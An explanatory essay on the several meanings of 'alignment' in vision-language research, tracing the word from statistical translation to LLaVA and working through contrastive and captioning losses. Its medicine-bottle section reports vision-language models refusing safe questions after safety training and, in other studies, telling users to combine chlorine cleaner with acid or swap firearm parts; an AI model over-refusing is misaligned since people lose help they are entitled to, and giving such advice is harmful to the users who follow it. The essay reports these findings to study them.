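# The two meanings of "alignment" in vision-language research

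## What are the things called alignment in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model processes images and text together, or links the two. Some of these models answer questions about a photograph, and others generate a picture from a written description. Researchers often use the word "alignment" for several different properties. It can mean that a model's internal encoding of a picture corresponds to its encoding of the matching words. It can also mean that the model behaves in line with people's intentions and values. Researchers also use it for whether an answer about a picture is true, how well a generated picture matches the request, and how closely a model's similarity ratings match a person's.

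### The parts of the model

Most models that answer questions about images have three parts, and *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) explains plainly how they connect. An image encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a vector, a list of numbers. A vector that a model uses internally to encode an image or a text is called a representation. The projector, a much smaller network, converts each patch vector into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words of the question together, as if they were all text, and produces an answer.

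Lee and colleagues joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion. They trained only a projector of 50 million parameters between the two. On MMMU-Pro, a demanding set of questions about images, the combined system scored 56.8%, against 42.3% when it received the questions without the images. So a very small projector can pass a good deal of visual information to the language model. But random guessing would score about 12%, so the 42.3% score suggests that much of what looks like skill with pictures can come from the language model alone.

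That experiment froze the encoder and the language model, whereas most developers now train the two together. A few designs do not use the three-part plan. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model family from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes models that turn a picture into a sequence of codes placed among the word tokens, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) examines training without a separate image encoder. Image-generating models work in the other direction. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which guide the network that generates the image.

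### What the training does

Contrastive image-text training uses pictures paired with captions. Developers adjust the network so that each picture's vector moves closer to the vector of its own caption and further from the vectors of other pictures' captions. CLIP and SigLIP, the encoders inside many vision-language models, are trained this way. The training does not concern conduct, so a well-captioned photograph of a bomb is as good an example as one of a cake. According to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), encoders trained this way emphasise the general meaning of a scene and discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. That loss could matter a lot for reading the small print on a label.

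Preference training uses pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to predict those judgements, then use its scores to train the main model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model directly on the pairs, without a separate scoring model. What counts as "better" depends on who marks the answers and what they look for. For the larger Apertus 1.5 model, the developers collected answers from 24 models and had a judge model score them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They then paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest. None of the preference data contained an image. A vision-language model can therefore go through a stage that its developers call preference alignment using only text, though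 the effects may still carry over to questions about images.

Safety training uses examples that teach a model to decline or handle harmful requests. It can be a form of preference training, distinguished only by the content of its examples. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 53,101 image-and-text requests for this purpose, including 10,115 pairs in which the same question appears with two different images and is safe with only one of them. For example, a question about how to configure attachments to shoot a group of people from a long distance is safe if the image shows a camera but not if it shows a rifle. The dataset is meant to correct two opposite errors: missing a danger that only the image reveals, and refusing a harmless request, such as one for an article condemning domestic violence, because the image looks upsetting.

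### Five meanings

*Cross-modal alignment* is the correspondence between a model's representations of images and its representations of the texts that describe them. It fails if, for example, the vector for a photograph of a pill bottle lies closer to the vector for the caption "a jar of sweets" than to the vector for the correct caption. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) uses "alignment" only in related senses, for connections between elements of different kinds of data, such as a speaker's gestures and the words that go with them.

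The result can depend on where in the model it is measured. In the system that Lee and colleagues built, the average image vector and the average word vector pointed in almost unrelated directions on entering the language model, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 (1 would mean the same direction). By layer 77, the similarity was 0.91. The distance between the regions that image and text representations occupy is called the modality gap. Closing it does not guarantee that each picture ends up near its own caption, because the regions can overlap while individual pictures remain closer to other captions than to their own.

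*Human-representational alignment* is agreement between a model and people about which things are similar or different. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses "representational alignment" for how similarly two or more information-processing systems, which can include people, encode things internally. Researchers typically ask people how similar pictures are and compare the judgements with the distances between the model's vectors, which doesn't require any text. A model is poorly aligned in this sense if it groups a white bottle of painkillers with a white bottle of bleach where people would group the painkillers with other medicines. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term differently, for the correspondence between image and text.

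*Faithfulness* is agreement between a model's answer and what the image shows. An unfaithful answer is called a hallucination. For example, the model might answer 500 mg when the label reads 200 mg, or mention a third bottle that is not there.

*Prompt adherence* is agreement between a generated image and its text prompt. *WeGenBench* (2026), a test for image-generating models, calls this "semantic alignment". If the prompt is for two blue bottles, an image with three bottles or two green ones is a failure. Checks usually cover objects, counts, colours and positions. *DesignTaste* (2026) points out that such checks are limited for open-ended design work, because several pictures can all contain what the prompt specifies and still differ greatly in how well they work.

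*Value alignment* means that a model behaves in line with what people intend and value, which includes refusing to help with harm. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives much the same wording as the common description. A model can fail by helping with something harmful or by refusing a harmless request. This meaning is the least settled of the five. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reports that papers seldom specify what they are aligning. Even a reader who knows which of the five meanings a paper uses may therefore not know what was measured.

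### A photograph of medicine bottles

Suppose a person photographs two medicine bottles and asks, "How many of these should I take?" The bottles have different brand names but contain the same painkiller. Each label gives a dose of one tablet, so taking one from each bottle would double the dose.

A model could encode the photograph well and still answer dangerously. Its internal vectors might contain the ingredient and the number on each label, yet it might answer "two of each" because two is a common dose for tablets. Cross-modal alignment would be good, but faithfulness and value alignment would both fail. Something similar happens in real models. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on 197 pairs of pictures, each with a normal picture and one edited to change a count, such as an ostrich with a third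 leg. The model counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the count from the model's internal states. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a probe at some intermediate layer put most of its probability on the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 62.5%.

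Tests on image encoders suggest the same thing. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL's answers barely changed when the image was altered. Classifiers using the encoders of six models could tell altered from clean images 72 to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%, so the encoders registered the changes, though imperfectly. Both experiments show only that a probe could recover the information, not that a model "knew" the right answer in any strong sense.

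A model may also misread the photograph but answer cautiously. It might describe the tablets as vitamins, then advise the person to check both labels and ask a pharmacist before combining them. The description is unfaithful to the picture, but the person comes to no harm. The caution may not depend on the picture at all, in which case the model would give the same advice about actual vitamins. This sort of caution can also make a model worse at answering safe questions. In *When Helpers Become Hazards*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.2-Vision-11B before and after training on a safety dataset, VLGuard. The share of safe questions that it answered properly fell from 94% to 54.5%, and its score on unsafe questions did not improve (32% before, 29.5% after). They counted a bare refusal of an unsafe question as wrong because it teaches the person nothing about the danger.

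A different model describes the photograph accurately but gives harmful advice. It names the painkiller in both bottles, reports the dose on each label as one tablet, and recommends taking the full dose from each. Every statement about the image is correct, so the description would get full marks on a test of faithfulness. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a very similar case with a chlorine-based disinfectant and an acidic toilet cleaner. A model based its answer on the label dose of each and told the user to combine them, which releases toxic chlorine gas.

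This kind of failure appears to be common among unsafe answers. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model seemed to neglect the danger in the image. In the other 63%, the answer discussed the dangerous thing but missed what it meant for safety, as when the model identified a firearm and then explained how to swap its components. The sample contained only failures, so it doesn't show how often the model fails. Also, an answer that leaves out a danger does not prove that the encoder missed it.

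Finally, a model can succeed throughout by reading both labels, pointing out that the bottles contain the same drug, giving the dose for one of them, warning against taking both, and asking about age and other medicines. GPT-4o came reasonably close on easier questions. In *Assessing the ability of GPT-4o to visually recognize medications*, its answers about 20 photographed medicines, including how to use them, scored an average of 3.55 out of 4. Some answers named an active ingredient that did not appear in the photograph, so part of that success came from the model's prior knowledge.

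Questions with a hidden risk are harder. In one item from Lou and colleagues, a person with insomnia photographs ibuprofen and asks about taking three at a time. A good answer warns that ibuprofen doesn't treat insomnia. The best of 18 models handled 57.2% of such unsafe questions properly. The models that the researchers tested on the same safety knowledge with text-only, multiple-choice questions scored above 80%, probably in part because multiple choice is easier than spotting a risk unprompted. These models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

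Two of the five meanings play no visible part in the example. The model generates no image, so prompt adherence does not arise, and a single answer reveals almost nothing about human-representational alignment. In a single case, a model can clearly succeed on one of the other three and fail on another. The three could still be correlated on average, just as height predicts weight even though some tall people are light. Encoding probably has some bearing on safety, since a model that cannot read a label cannot warn about what is on it. But finding out how strong the connection is, and whether improving one property improves another, requires measuring both properties on the same models.

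### Ambiguity and conflation

The word "alignment" is ambiguous because it has several meanings. Conflating them means treating evidence for one kind of alignment as evidence for another without an argument or measurement that links them, which is a mistake in reasoning. Suppose a team shows that its model places photographs of medicines closer to their captions, calls the model "better aligned", and concludes that it is safer for patients to use. In exact terms, the team has concluded that value alignment improved because cross-modal alignment improved, without showing that one follows from the other. If the team had also tested the advice that patients receive, it would have evidence for its conclusion, even if the paper used "alignment" loosely.

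Other machine learning terms have the same problem. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) uses Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for terms that have several meanings. One of its examples is "generalization", which can mean doing well on held-out test data or in a new setting. The paper argues that conflating the two leads people to overestimate what current systems can do.

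A paper can use "alignment" in two senses without conflating them, for instance by measuring each separately. People can also conflate the two without using the word, as when a hospital assumes that a model that reads labels accurately will give safe advice. Finding both senses in a paper therefore does not show that the word caused an error. To show that, one would have to find an inference that seems valid when stated with "alignment" but fails when precise terms replace the word.

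## How did one word come to name both?

"Alignment" was a technical term in language research long before people concerned about the dangers of advanced AI applied it to the conduct of AI systems. Machine translation researchers used it for matching words across languages, and computer vision researchers extended it to matching words with images. Psychologists and neuroscientists also came to use it in comparing how different minds and brains represent things. These uses seem to have developed largely separately, but the matching and conduct senses came together in 2023 in a model called LLaVA.

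### From matching words to matching images

Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM tried to translate French into English using statistics. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), they treated each French word as the product of an English word, and described the English word as "aligned with the word that it produces". In the pair "John loves Mary" and "Jean aime Marie", "John" aligns with "Jean". In "John loves nobody" and "Jean n'aime personne", "nobody" aligns with both "n'" and "personne". The full set of links for a pair of sentences is an alignment.

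Canada's parliament publishes its debates in English and French, which gave the researchers about three million pairs of matching sentences. Nobody had marked which word went with which, so they had to infer the alignments. Their program started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of any English word. It estimated the probability of each possible alignment, used the results to update its translation probabilities, and repeated the process. After training on 40,000 pairs, it gave "le" a probability of 0.61 as the translation of "the". For "hear", the most probable translation was "bravo", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members say "Bravo!"

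*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) formalized the definition. An English sentence of $l$ words and a French sentence of $m$ words have $lm$ possible links between their words. Any subset of those links is an alignment, so there are $2^{lm}$ alignments, or 512 for a pair of three-word sentences. The model gives each alignment a probability of being correct.

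Karpathy and Li (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, took up nearly the same problem for photographs. A caption usually refers to particular parts of an image without recording which parts. If it mentions a tabby cat and a wooden table, a model has to work out which region shows the cat and which the table. Karpathy and Li took 19 detected regions of each image, plus the image as a whole, and turned each into a vector $v_i$. They turned each word of the caption into a vector $s_t$ of the same length. The score for an image and a caption was

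$$S = \sum_t \max_i v_i^{\top} s_t$$

The model finds the best-fitting region for each word and adds up the fits. Training raises the scores of true pairs above those of mismatched pairs by a margin.

This paper uses the word in several senses. Words align with image regions, as English words had aligned with French ones. Whole images and sentences are also "aligned" if they belong together. And the training objective "aligns the two modalities", images and language, by giving them a shared space of vectors. The IBM group had looked for links that already existed in the text. Karpathy and Li also looked for links, but found them by changing the vectors until related words and regions lay close together. "Aligning" two things could now mean making them correspond as well as discovering how they do.

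A few years later, the standard vocabulary still separated these ideas. Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017), in *Multimodal Machine Learning*, listed alignment as one of five challenges for systems that combine different kinds of data, alongside representation, translation, fusion and co-learning. They defined it as finding correspondences between the parts of two items, such as the steps of a recipe and the moments of a cooking video. They traced many alignment methods to statistical machine translation and the comparison of genome sequences. For models that encode images and text separately but constrain the two sets of vectors to be similar, they used the term "coordinated representation" and discussed the result under representation.

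By that scheme, work on the best-known image-text models of 2021 was mainly about representation. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions from 400 million pairs. They described the result as a "multi-modal embedding space". In their pseudocode, "aligned" describes the training data, a batch of images and their matching texts.

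Other researchers working on similar models that year applied the word to the representations themselves. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) introduced a Google model trained on more than a billion images and their web descriptions. Jia, Yang and colleagues named it ALIGN, an approximate acronym for "A Large-scale ImaGe and Noisy-text embedding", and wrote that it "learns to align visual and language representations". *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) then made alignment a step in how a model processes its input. Earlier models had fed image and word vectors into a joint network although the two "reside in their own spaces", which made it hard for the network to relate them. Li and colleagues added a training objective that pushes separate image and text encoders to produce matching vectors before the joint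 network receives them. All the parts train together, so "before" in the title refers to the order of processing, not to an earlier stage of training.

By 2021, "alignment" could mean a correspondence between the parts of an image and a text, between the whole image and the whole text, or between two spaces of vectors. These are related, but a model can achieve one without another. For instance, if only one caption in a batch mentions a cat, a model can match a photograph of a cat to that caption without linking each word to the right object.

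### Comparing minds, brains and models

Researchers who compare minds, by contrast, wanted to know whether two people, or a person and a monkey, represent the world in the same way. They could not compare the representations number by number, because the numbers from a brain scan and from a neural network's internal activity measure different things.

Researchers can get around this by comparing relationships. According to a survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues, the psychologists Shepard and Chipman were doing this by 1970, and the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues presented a general framework, representational similarity analysis, in 2008. A researcher shows both systems the same images, calculates how different each system's responses are to every pair of images, and compares the two resulting tables of differences. If both systems respond similarly to a cat and a dog,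 and differently to a cat and a lorry, that counts towards agreement, even if they encode the cat differently.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared people with other primates in 2008. In 2014, researchers began comparing deep neural networks with recordings of brain activity, and in 2018 Peterson and colleagues compared a network's representations of images with people's judgements of which images were similar. By then such comparisons were also a topic in machine learning, because a network that groups images very differently from people might also generalise differently.

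The 2008 method has "similarity" in its name, and "alignment" became established only gradually. Muttenthaler and colleagues list competing names, including "latent space alignment", "conceptual alignment", "systems alignment" and "model alignment". They suspect that different fields have duplicated each other's work because they lack a shared language, and they propose "representational alignment" as the general term.

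The survey defines "representational alignment" broadly. The definition includes bringing two systems' representations into a shared space, for example by learning to project the outputs of an image model and a text model into a joint space, which is also called cross-modal alignment. So when Shu and colleagues use "representational alignment" for the match between images and text, their usage fits this definition, even though another reader may expect a comparison with people. The survey also includes an older study that is closer to the translation problem. In 2002, Goldstone and Rogosky tried to work out which concepts in one system corresponded to which in another, without being given any matches in advance.

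### From a safety problem to a training stage

The use of "alignment" to describe conduct has a separate history. Around 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, were writing about value alignment. They asked how to make future systems, much more capable than those of the time, pursue what people actually want.

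*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher who works on existential risks from AI, gives an insider's account of what happened next. According to the essay, safety researchers introduced the term for the hard technical problem of building a system that people could delegate to and trust not to act against them. Most other AI researchers weren't thinking about the problem, and some found it silly to talk about a system having goals of its own.

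GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, changed this. If a user typed a few English fruit names followed by their French equivalents, GPT-3 would continue the list correctly. But it had learned only to predict text and did not reliably follow instructions, so users had to find clever ways to get it to translate. That made the difference between what a model *can* do and what it is disposed to do a practical problem for anyone building a product.

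In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI called the objective of predicting web text "misaligned" because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their solution was InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, trained GPT-3 on example answers the contractors had written, and then used RLHF to train it on the contractors' rankings of its outputs. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

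The InstructGPT paper refers to "our alignment procedure" and calls the resulting loss of performance on some standard tests an "alignment tax". In this usage, alignment is something a developer does to a model at a particular point in training, and the lost performance can be measured. OpenAI had already discussed misalignment in an existing model in its 2021 paper on Codex, which writes computer code, but InstructGPT attached the word to a procedure that other developers could copy.

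Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values". They also counted truthfulness among the things that users implicitly want. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the text provided, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Keeping to a source text is the counterpart of describing an image faithfully, which may help explain why researchers who later trained vision-language models to describe images accurately also called that work alignment.

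### The dispute over the word

Some safety researchers thought their term had lost its meaning. One essay distinguishes getting a language model to *do* what people want from getting it to *want* to do what people want. A model can fail at the first because it lacks the ability, which isn't an alignment failure in the older sense. For example, if a vision-language model misreads a blurred label, there may be nothing wrong with its aims.

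The essay also distinguishes behaving as intended from acting on a person's values. A translation app needs only to translate when asked. An agent that decides what to do next needs a much better understanding of what its user cares about, and its mistakes may be hard to undo. A developer who calls a model "pretty aligned" may only mean that it behaves like a good translation app. The description also leaves out how the developer knows this. The essay treats checking whether a model is trustworthy as a separate problem that could be harder than alignment.

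The safety community contributed to the confusion. According to the essay, its members had also used "alignment" to mean their own community, the goal of preventing AI from destroying humanity, and any technical work towards that goal. They still disagree about how broad the word should be. Some regard research on following instructions as ordinary product improvement with a safety label. Others find it useful to have one name for a family of related problems, as long as people specify which one they are working on.

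According to the essay, all the main confusions make the situation look safer than it is. That seems right for the ones it lists, such as treating a well-behaved chatbot as evidence about a future autonomous agent. But a loose definition can also make the situation look worse than it is. If every wrong answer counts as misalignment, a model that miscounts apples seems to have something wrong with its values.

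In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) made the more theoretical criticism that "alignment" works in a similar way to an empty signifier, an idea they borrowed from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier is a term without a fixed meaning that people can rally around because each group supplies its own. Laclau thought this vagueness also serves power, since whoever supplies the meaning gains influence. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but the phrase doesn't specify which values or whose. Kirk and colleagues found researchers using "alignment" for agreement with people's wants, preferences, intentions, goals, motives or standards, and also for avoiding harm or reducing far-future risks.

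Researchers can't leave the term vague when they collect data, because raters need instructions. Kirk and colleagues therefore proposed that researchers report two decisions. One is whether they ask about something broad, such as which answer is better, or a specific quality, such as honesty. The other is whether they define that quality in detail or let raters interpret it. For WebGPT, a model that answers questions using web pages, OpenAI gave raters a video and detailed instructions so they would judge consistently. At the other extreme, one study asked people how far an edited answer improved "alignment with human values" without defining the phrase.

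This criticism applies less to Ouyang and colleagues, who stated whose preferences they used and so gave the word some meaning. Many later researchers seem to have been less specific. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values. The papers relied heavily on preferences instead, which Ahmed and colleagues think can reduce complicated ideas to a choice between two options.

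None of the meanings that Kirk and colleagues list involves matching images and text. The image-text sense is much less empty, because a researcher can check whether a photograph's vector is closest to its own caption's vector. So vision-language researchers use the same word for a fairly concrete technical idea and a vague, contested one.

### LLaVA uses both senses

In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues introduced LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, a chatbot made by further training Meta's LLaMA language model. They chose Vicuna because it was the best publicly available model at following instructions in language tasks. So LLaVA's image encoder came from research on matching images with text, and its language model came from work on making chatbots do what people ask.

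The wording reflects both origins. The introduction describes the goal as an assistant "aligned with human intent", credits ChatGPT and GPT-4 with showing the power of "aligned LLMs", and presents Vicuna and similar models as attempts to improve a language model's "alignment ability". A few pages later, the first stage of training is headed "Pre-training for Feature Alignment", where the word refers to image vectors.

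In that stage, Liu and colleagues used 595,000 captioned images. They kept the image encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the projector between them, so that the language model would predict each image's caption. They did this to align the image features with the language model's word vectors. They also described the stage as training a "compatible visual tokenizer", a component that turns images into input the language model can use.

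"Compatible" may be the more accurate word. CLIP's training directly rewards matching images and captions for having similar vectors. LLaVA's first stage rewards correct captions, and the image vectors can end up anywhere the language model can use them. The language model in Lee and colleagues' system, for example, could use image vectors that pointed in a very different direction from its word vectors. The meaning of "feature alignment" had therefore changed again, from vectors that lie close together to vectors that another network can use.

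In the second stage, Liu and colleagues trained both the projector and the language model on 158,000 examples of instructions and responses about images, to make LLaVA a better assistant. GPT-4 had written the examples from captions and object coordinates, without seeing the images. This stage had more to do with serving people's intentions, but it was called "Fine-tuning End-to-End", and the word "alignment" was in the name of the first stage, which taught the model to use images.

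Liu and colleagues keep the two meanings distinct. They specify what they are aligning in each case, and they do not present feature alignment as evidence that the model serves human intent. *MiniGPT-4* (2023), which describes a model that appeared the same month and also used Vicuna, similarly gives its aim as aligning visual information with a language model. It also uses "aligned" for the image-text pairs in the training data.

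The name of LLaVA's first stage spread quickly, with variations. By June 2023 it had appeared in *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), the notes from a tutorial at a major computer vision conference. In August, *StableLLaVA* (2023) called the purpose of the stage "modality alignment". In December, *LLaVA-Grounding* (2023) used the heading "pretraining for alignment" and explained below it that this meant feature alignment and "granularity alignment". *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, still labels LLaVA's first stage "feature alignment". A handful of papers can show that a usage caught on, but not how common it is compared with the word's other senses. Measuring that would require counting the senses across a large sample of titles or abstracts.

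The shortened headings are the most likely to mislead. In work on language models, an "alignment stage" normally means preference or safety training near the end of development. In a model built like LLaVA, it can mean training the projector at the start. If a developer reports skipping the alignment stage, some readers will expect a model that cannot make sense of images, and others will expect one that understands them but may be unhelpful or unsafe. Later in 2023, LLaVA-RLHF added preference training to a model of this kind, so a single model could go through "alignment" twice, in two senses.

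## What does each kind of training reward?

Developers train a network by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss, a number computed from the network's outputs on training examples. The formula for the loss is the most exact statement of what a stage of training rewards, and a better guide than the stage's name. A model may also pick up properties that the training does not directly reward.

### Matching images with captions

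Suppose a batch contains $N$ images and their $N$ captions. The image encoder turns image $i$ into a vector $u_i$ and the text encoder turns caption $j$ into a vector $t_j$, both of length 1. Their dot product $s_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity, which is 0 if the vectors are at right angles. Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025), in *To Align or Not to Align*, write the standard contrastive loss from images to captions as

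$$L_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. A lower temperature $\tau$ makes differences in similarity affect this probability more. Swapping the roles of images and captions gives $L_{T \to I}$, the loss for finding the right image for each caption. The symmetric loss is the average of the two losses.

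Take a batch of two images and two captions with these similarities, where the correct pairs lie on the diagonal:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Image 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

With a temperature of 0.1, the similarities become 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 2.5. For image 1, the probability of the right caption is $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{2})$, or 0.73, which contributes $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ to the loss. For image 2, the probability is 0.82, which contributes 0.20. The average image-to-text loss is about 0.26.

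In the text-to-image direction, the model compares each caption with the images down its column. It assigns caption 1's own image a probability of 0.88, which contributes 0.13 to the loss. It assigns caption 2's own image a probability of 0.62, which contributes 0.47, because the wrong image is nearly as similar to the caption as the right one. The average is about 0.30, and averaging that with the image-to-text loss gives a symmetric loss of about 0.28. A model that gave both options equal probability would have a loss of 0.69.

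Only the differences between similarities affect this loss. If all four went up by 0.5, the correct pairs would score 0.80 and 0.75, and the loss would still be 0.28. So contrastive training rewards a model for ranking the right caption above the others in the batch, even if the image and caption vectors aren't especially close. This is one reason a modality gap can remain even when training reaches a low loss.

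The captions also limit what the model learns. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider captions that omit some attributes of an image and get others wrong, such as one that calls a large black cat red and doesn't mention its size. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best solution to a simplified contrastive objective keeps only the attributes that captions report reliably. If a dataset's captions always left out size and sometimes misstated colour, the representation would omit both and keep shape.

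Ignoring unreliable attributes can be useful, since it may help a model cope when conditions change. But it would be bad if a model trained on photographs of medicine ignored the dose because the captions said only "a bottle of painkillers". The proof doesn't strictly cover the loss developers use in practice, though the general point seems likely to hold.

### Predicting captions

The first stage of training in a model like LLaVA uses a different loss. Let $I$ be an image, $g$ the image encoder, $P$ the projector and $y_1, \dots, y_M$ the words of the caption (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words). The captioning loss is

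$$L_{\text{cap}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p\big(y_m \mid P(g(I)),\, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1}\big)$$

The language model predicts each word from the converted image and the words before it, while only the projector learns.

Suppose the caption is "two bottles of pills" and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. The loss is 0.69 + 0.92 + 0.11 + 0.69, or about 2.41. If the projector learns to convey the objects better and the probability of "bottles" rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 1.71.

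No term in this formula compares an image vector with a text vector. The loss also depends on the model's skill with language, since "of" is likely to follow "two bottles" whatever the image shows.

For this kind of training, the loss is a poor guide to the finished model's performance. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 on different amounts of data, up to about 1.8 million examples. They then gave each version the same further training and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. The loss kept falling as the data grew, but the benchmark scores levelled off before one million examples. In another experiment, they trained on the same captions twice. The loss dropped sharply at the start of the second pass, probably because the model had begun to memorise the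 captions, but the benchmark scores hardly changed.

### Measuring the match

Cosine similarity is the simplest measure of cross-modal alignment. It compares one image with one text and is the basis of CLIPScore, a common metric for captions and generated images. It only makes sense if the two encoders map to the same space, as CLIP's do. Even then, a single score means little without others for comparison. In the example above, a correct pair scored 0.25 and a wrong pair scored 0.20.

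Separately trained models have no shared space, and their vectors may have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers therefore give $n$ images to one model and the $n$ matching captions to the other, then compare the relationships among the image vectors with those among the caption vectors. Psychologists and neuroscientists had already used this approach to compare minds and brains.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts with two tables. $K_A$ contains the dot product of every pair of image vectors, and $K_B$ contains the same for the caption vectors. After centring both tables, which removes the effect of each model's average vector, a researcher computes

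$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B \rangle}{\lVert K_A \rVert \, \lVert K_B \rVert}$$

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each treated as one long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a model's vectors together, or stretching them all by the same factor, doesn't change it. So CKA can equal 1 even if every image vector is at right angles to the vector of its own caption.

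A less demanding measure counts shared nearest neighbours. For each image, a researcher finds the $k$ most similar images according to the vision model, and for its caption the $k$ most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the average overlap:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{A}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{B}(i)|}{k}$$

If three of an image's ten neighbours match those of its caption, the image scores 0.3. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are.

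Huang and colleagues designed the Modality Integration Rate for the modality gap inside a vision-language model. At each layer $\ell$ of the language model, they treat the image vectors as one cloud of points and the text vectors as another. They compare the centres of the clouds, $\mu_v$ and $\mu_t$, and their spreads, which the covariance matrices $\Sigma_v$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe:

$$\text{MIR} = \log \sum_{\ell} \Big[ \lVert \mu_{v,\ell} - \mu_{t,\ell} \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{v,\ell} + \Sigma_{t,\ell} - 2(\Sigma_{v,\ell}\Sigma_{t,\ell})^{1/2}\big) \Big]$$

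The first part of the score grows as the centres of the clouds move apart, and the second grows as their shapes differ more, so a lower score means a smaller gap. To make layers comparable, each layer is first rescaled so that its text vectors have an average length of 1, and outliers are discarded.

This score tracked the benchmark results much more closely than the captioning loss did, and it levelled off at about the same point as those results. Huang and colleagues also added a small trainable component that adjusts the image vectors at each layer. This lowered the score for two models and raised their average benchmark results by 1.5% and 0.9%. The benchmarks tested perception, knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether the gap is related to unsafe answers.

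Huang and colleagues also computed the Modality Integration Rate for 100 photographs with their own captions, then for the same photographs with unrelated news text, and the score barely changed. They count this as an advantage because anyone can compute the score without finding matched data, and by default they combine photographs with news articles. But it also makes the score a poor test of whether a model connects a picture to the right words. Shuffling the captions would make a model's contrastive loss much worse but hardly affect its Modality Integration Rate.

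### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can use CKA and shared neighbours to test whether a vision model and a language model encode the world alike, even if the two were trained separately. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different objectives and with different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and captions are like shadows of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either might come to represent the world itself.

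Huh and colleagues gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how many neighbours the two kinds of model shared. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. Those that shared more neighbours with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

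Their explanation is that few representations can support many tasks at once. Learning more tasks therefore leaves a model fewer suitable representations, and larger models are more likely to find one. They also point out that models that receive different information may never match completely. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

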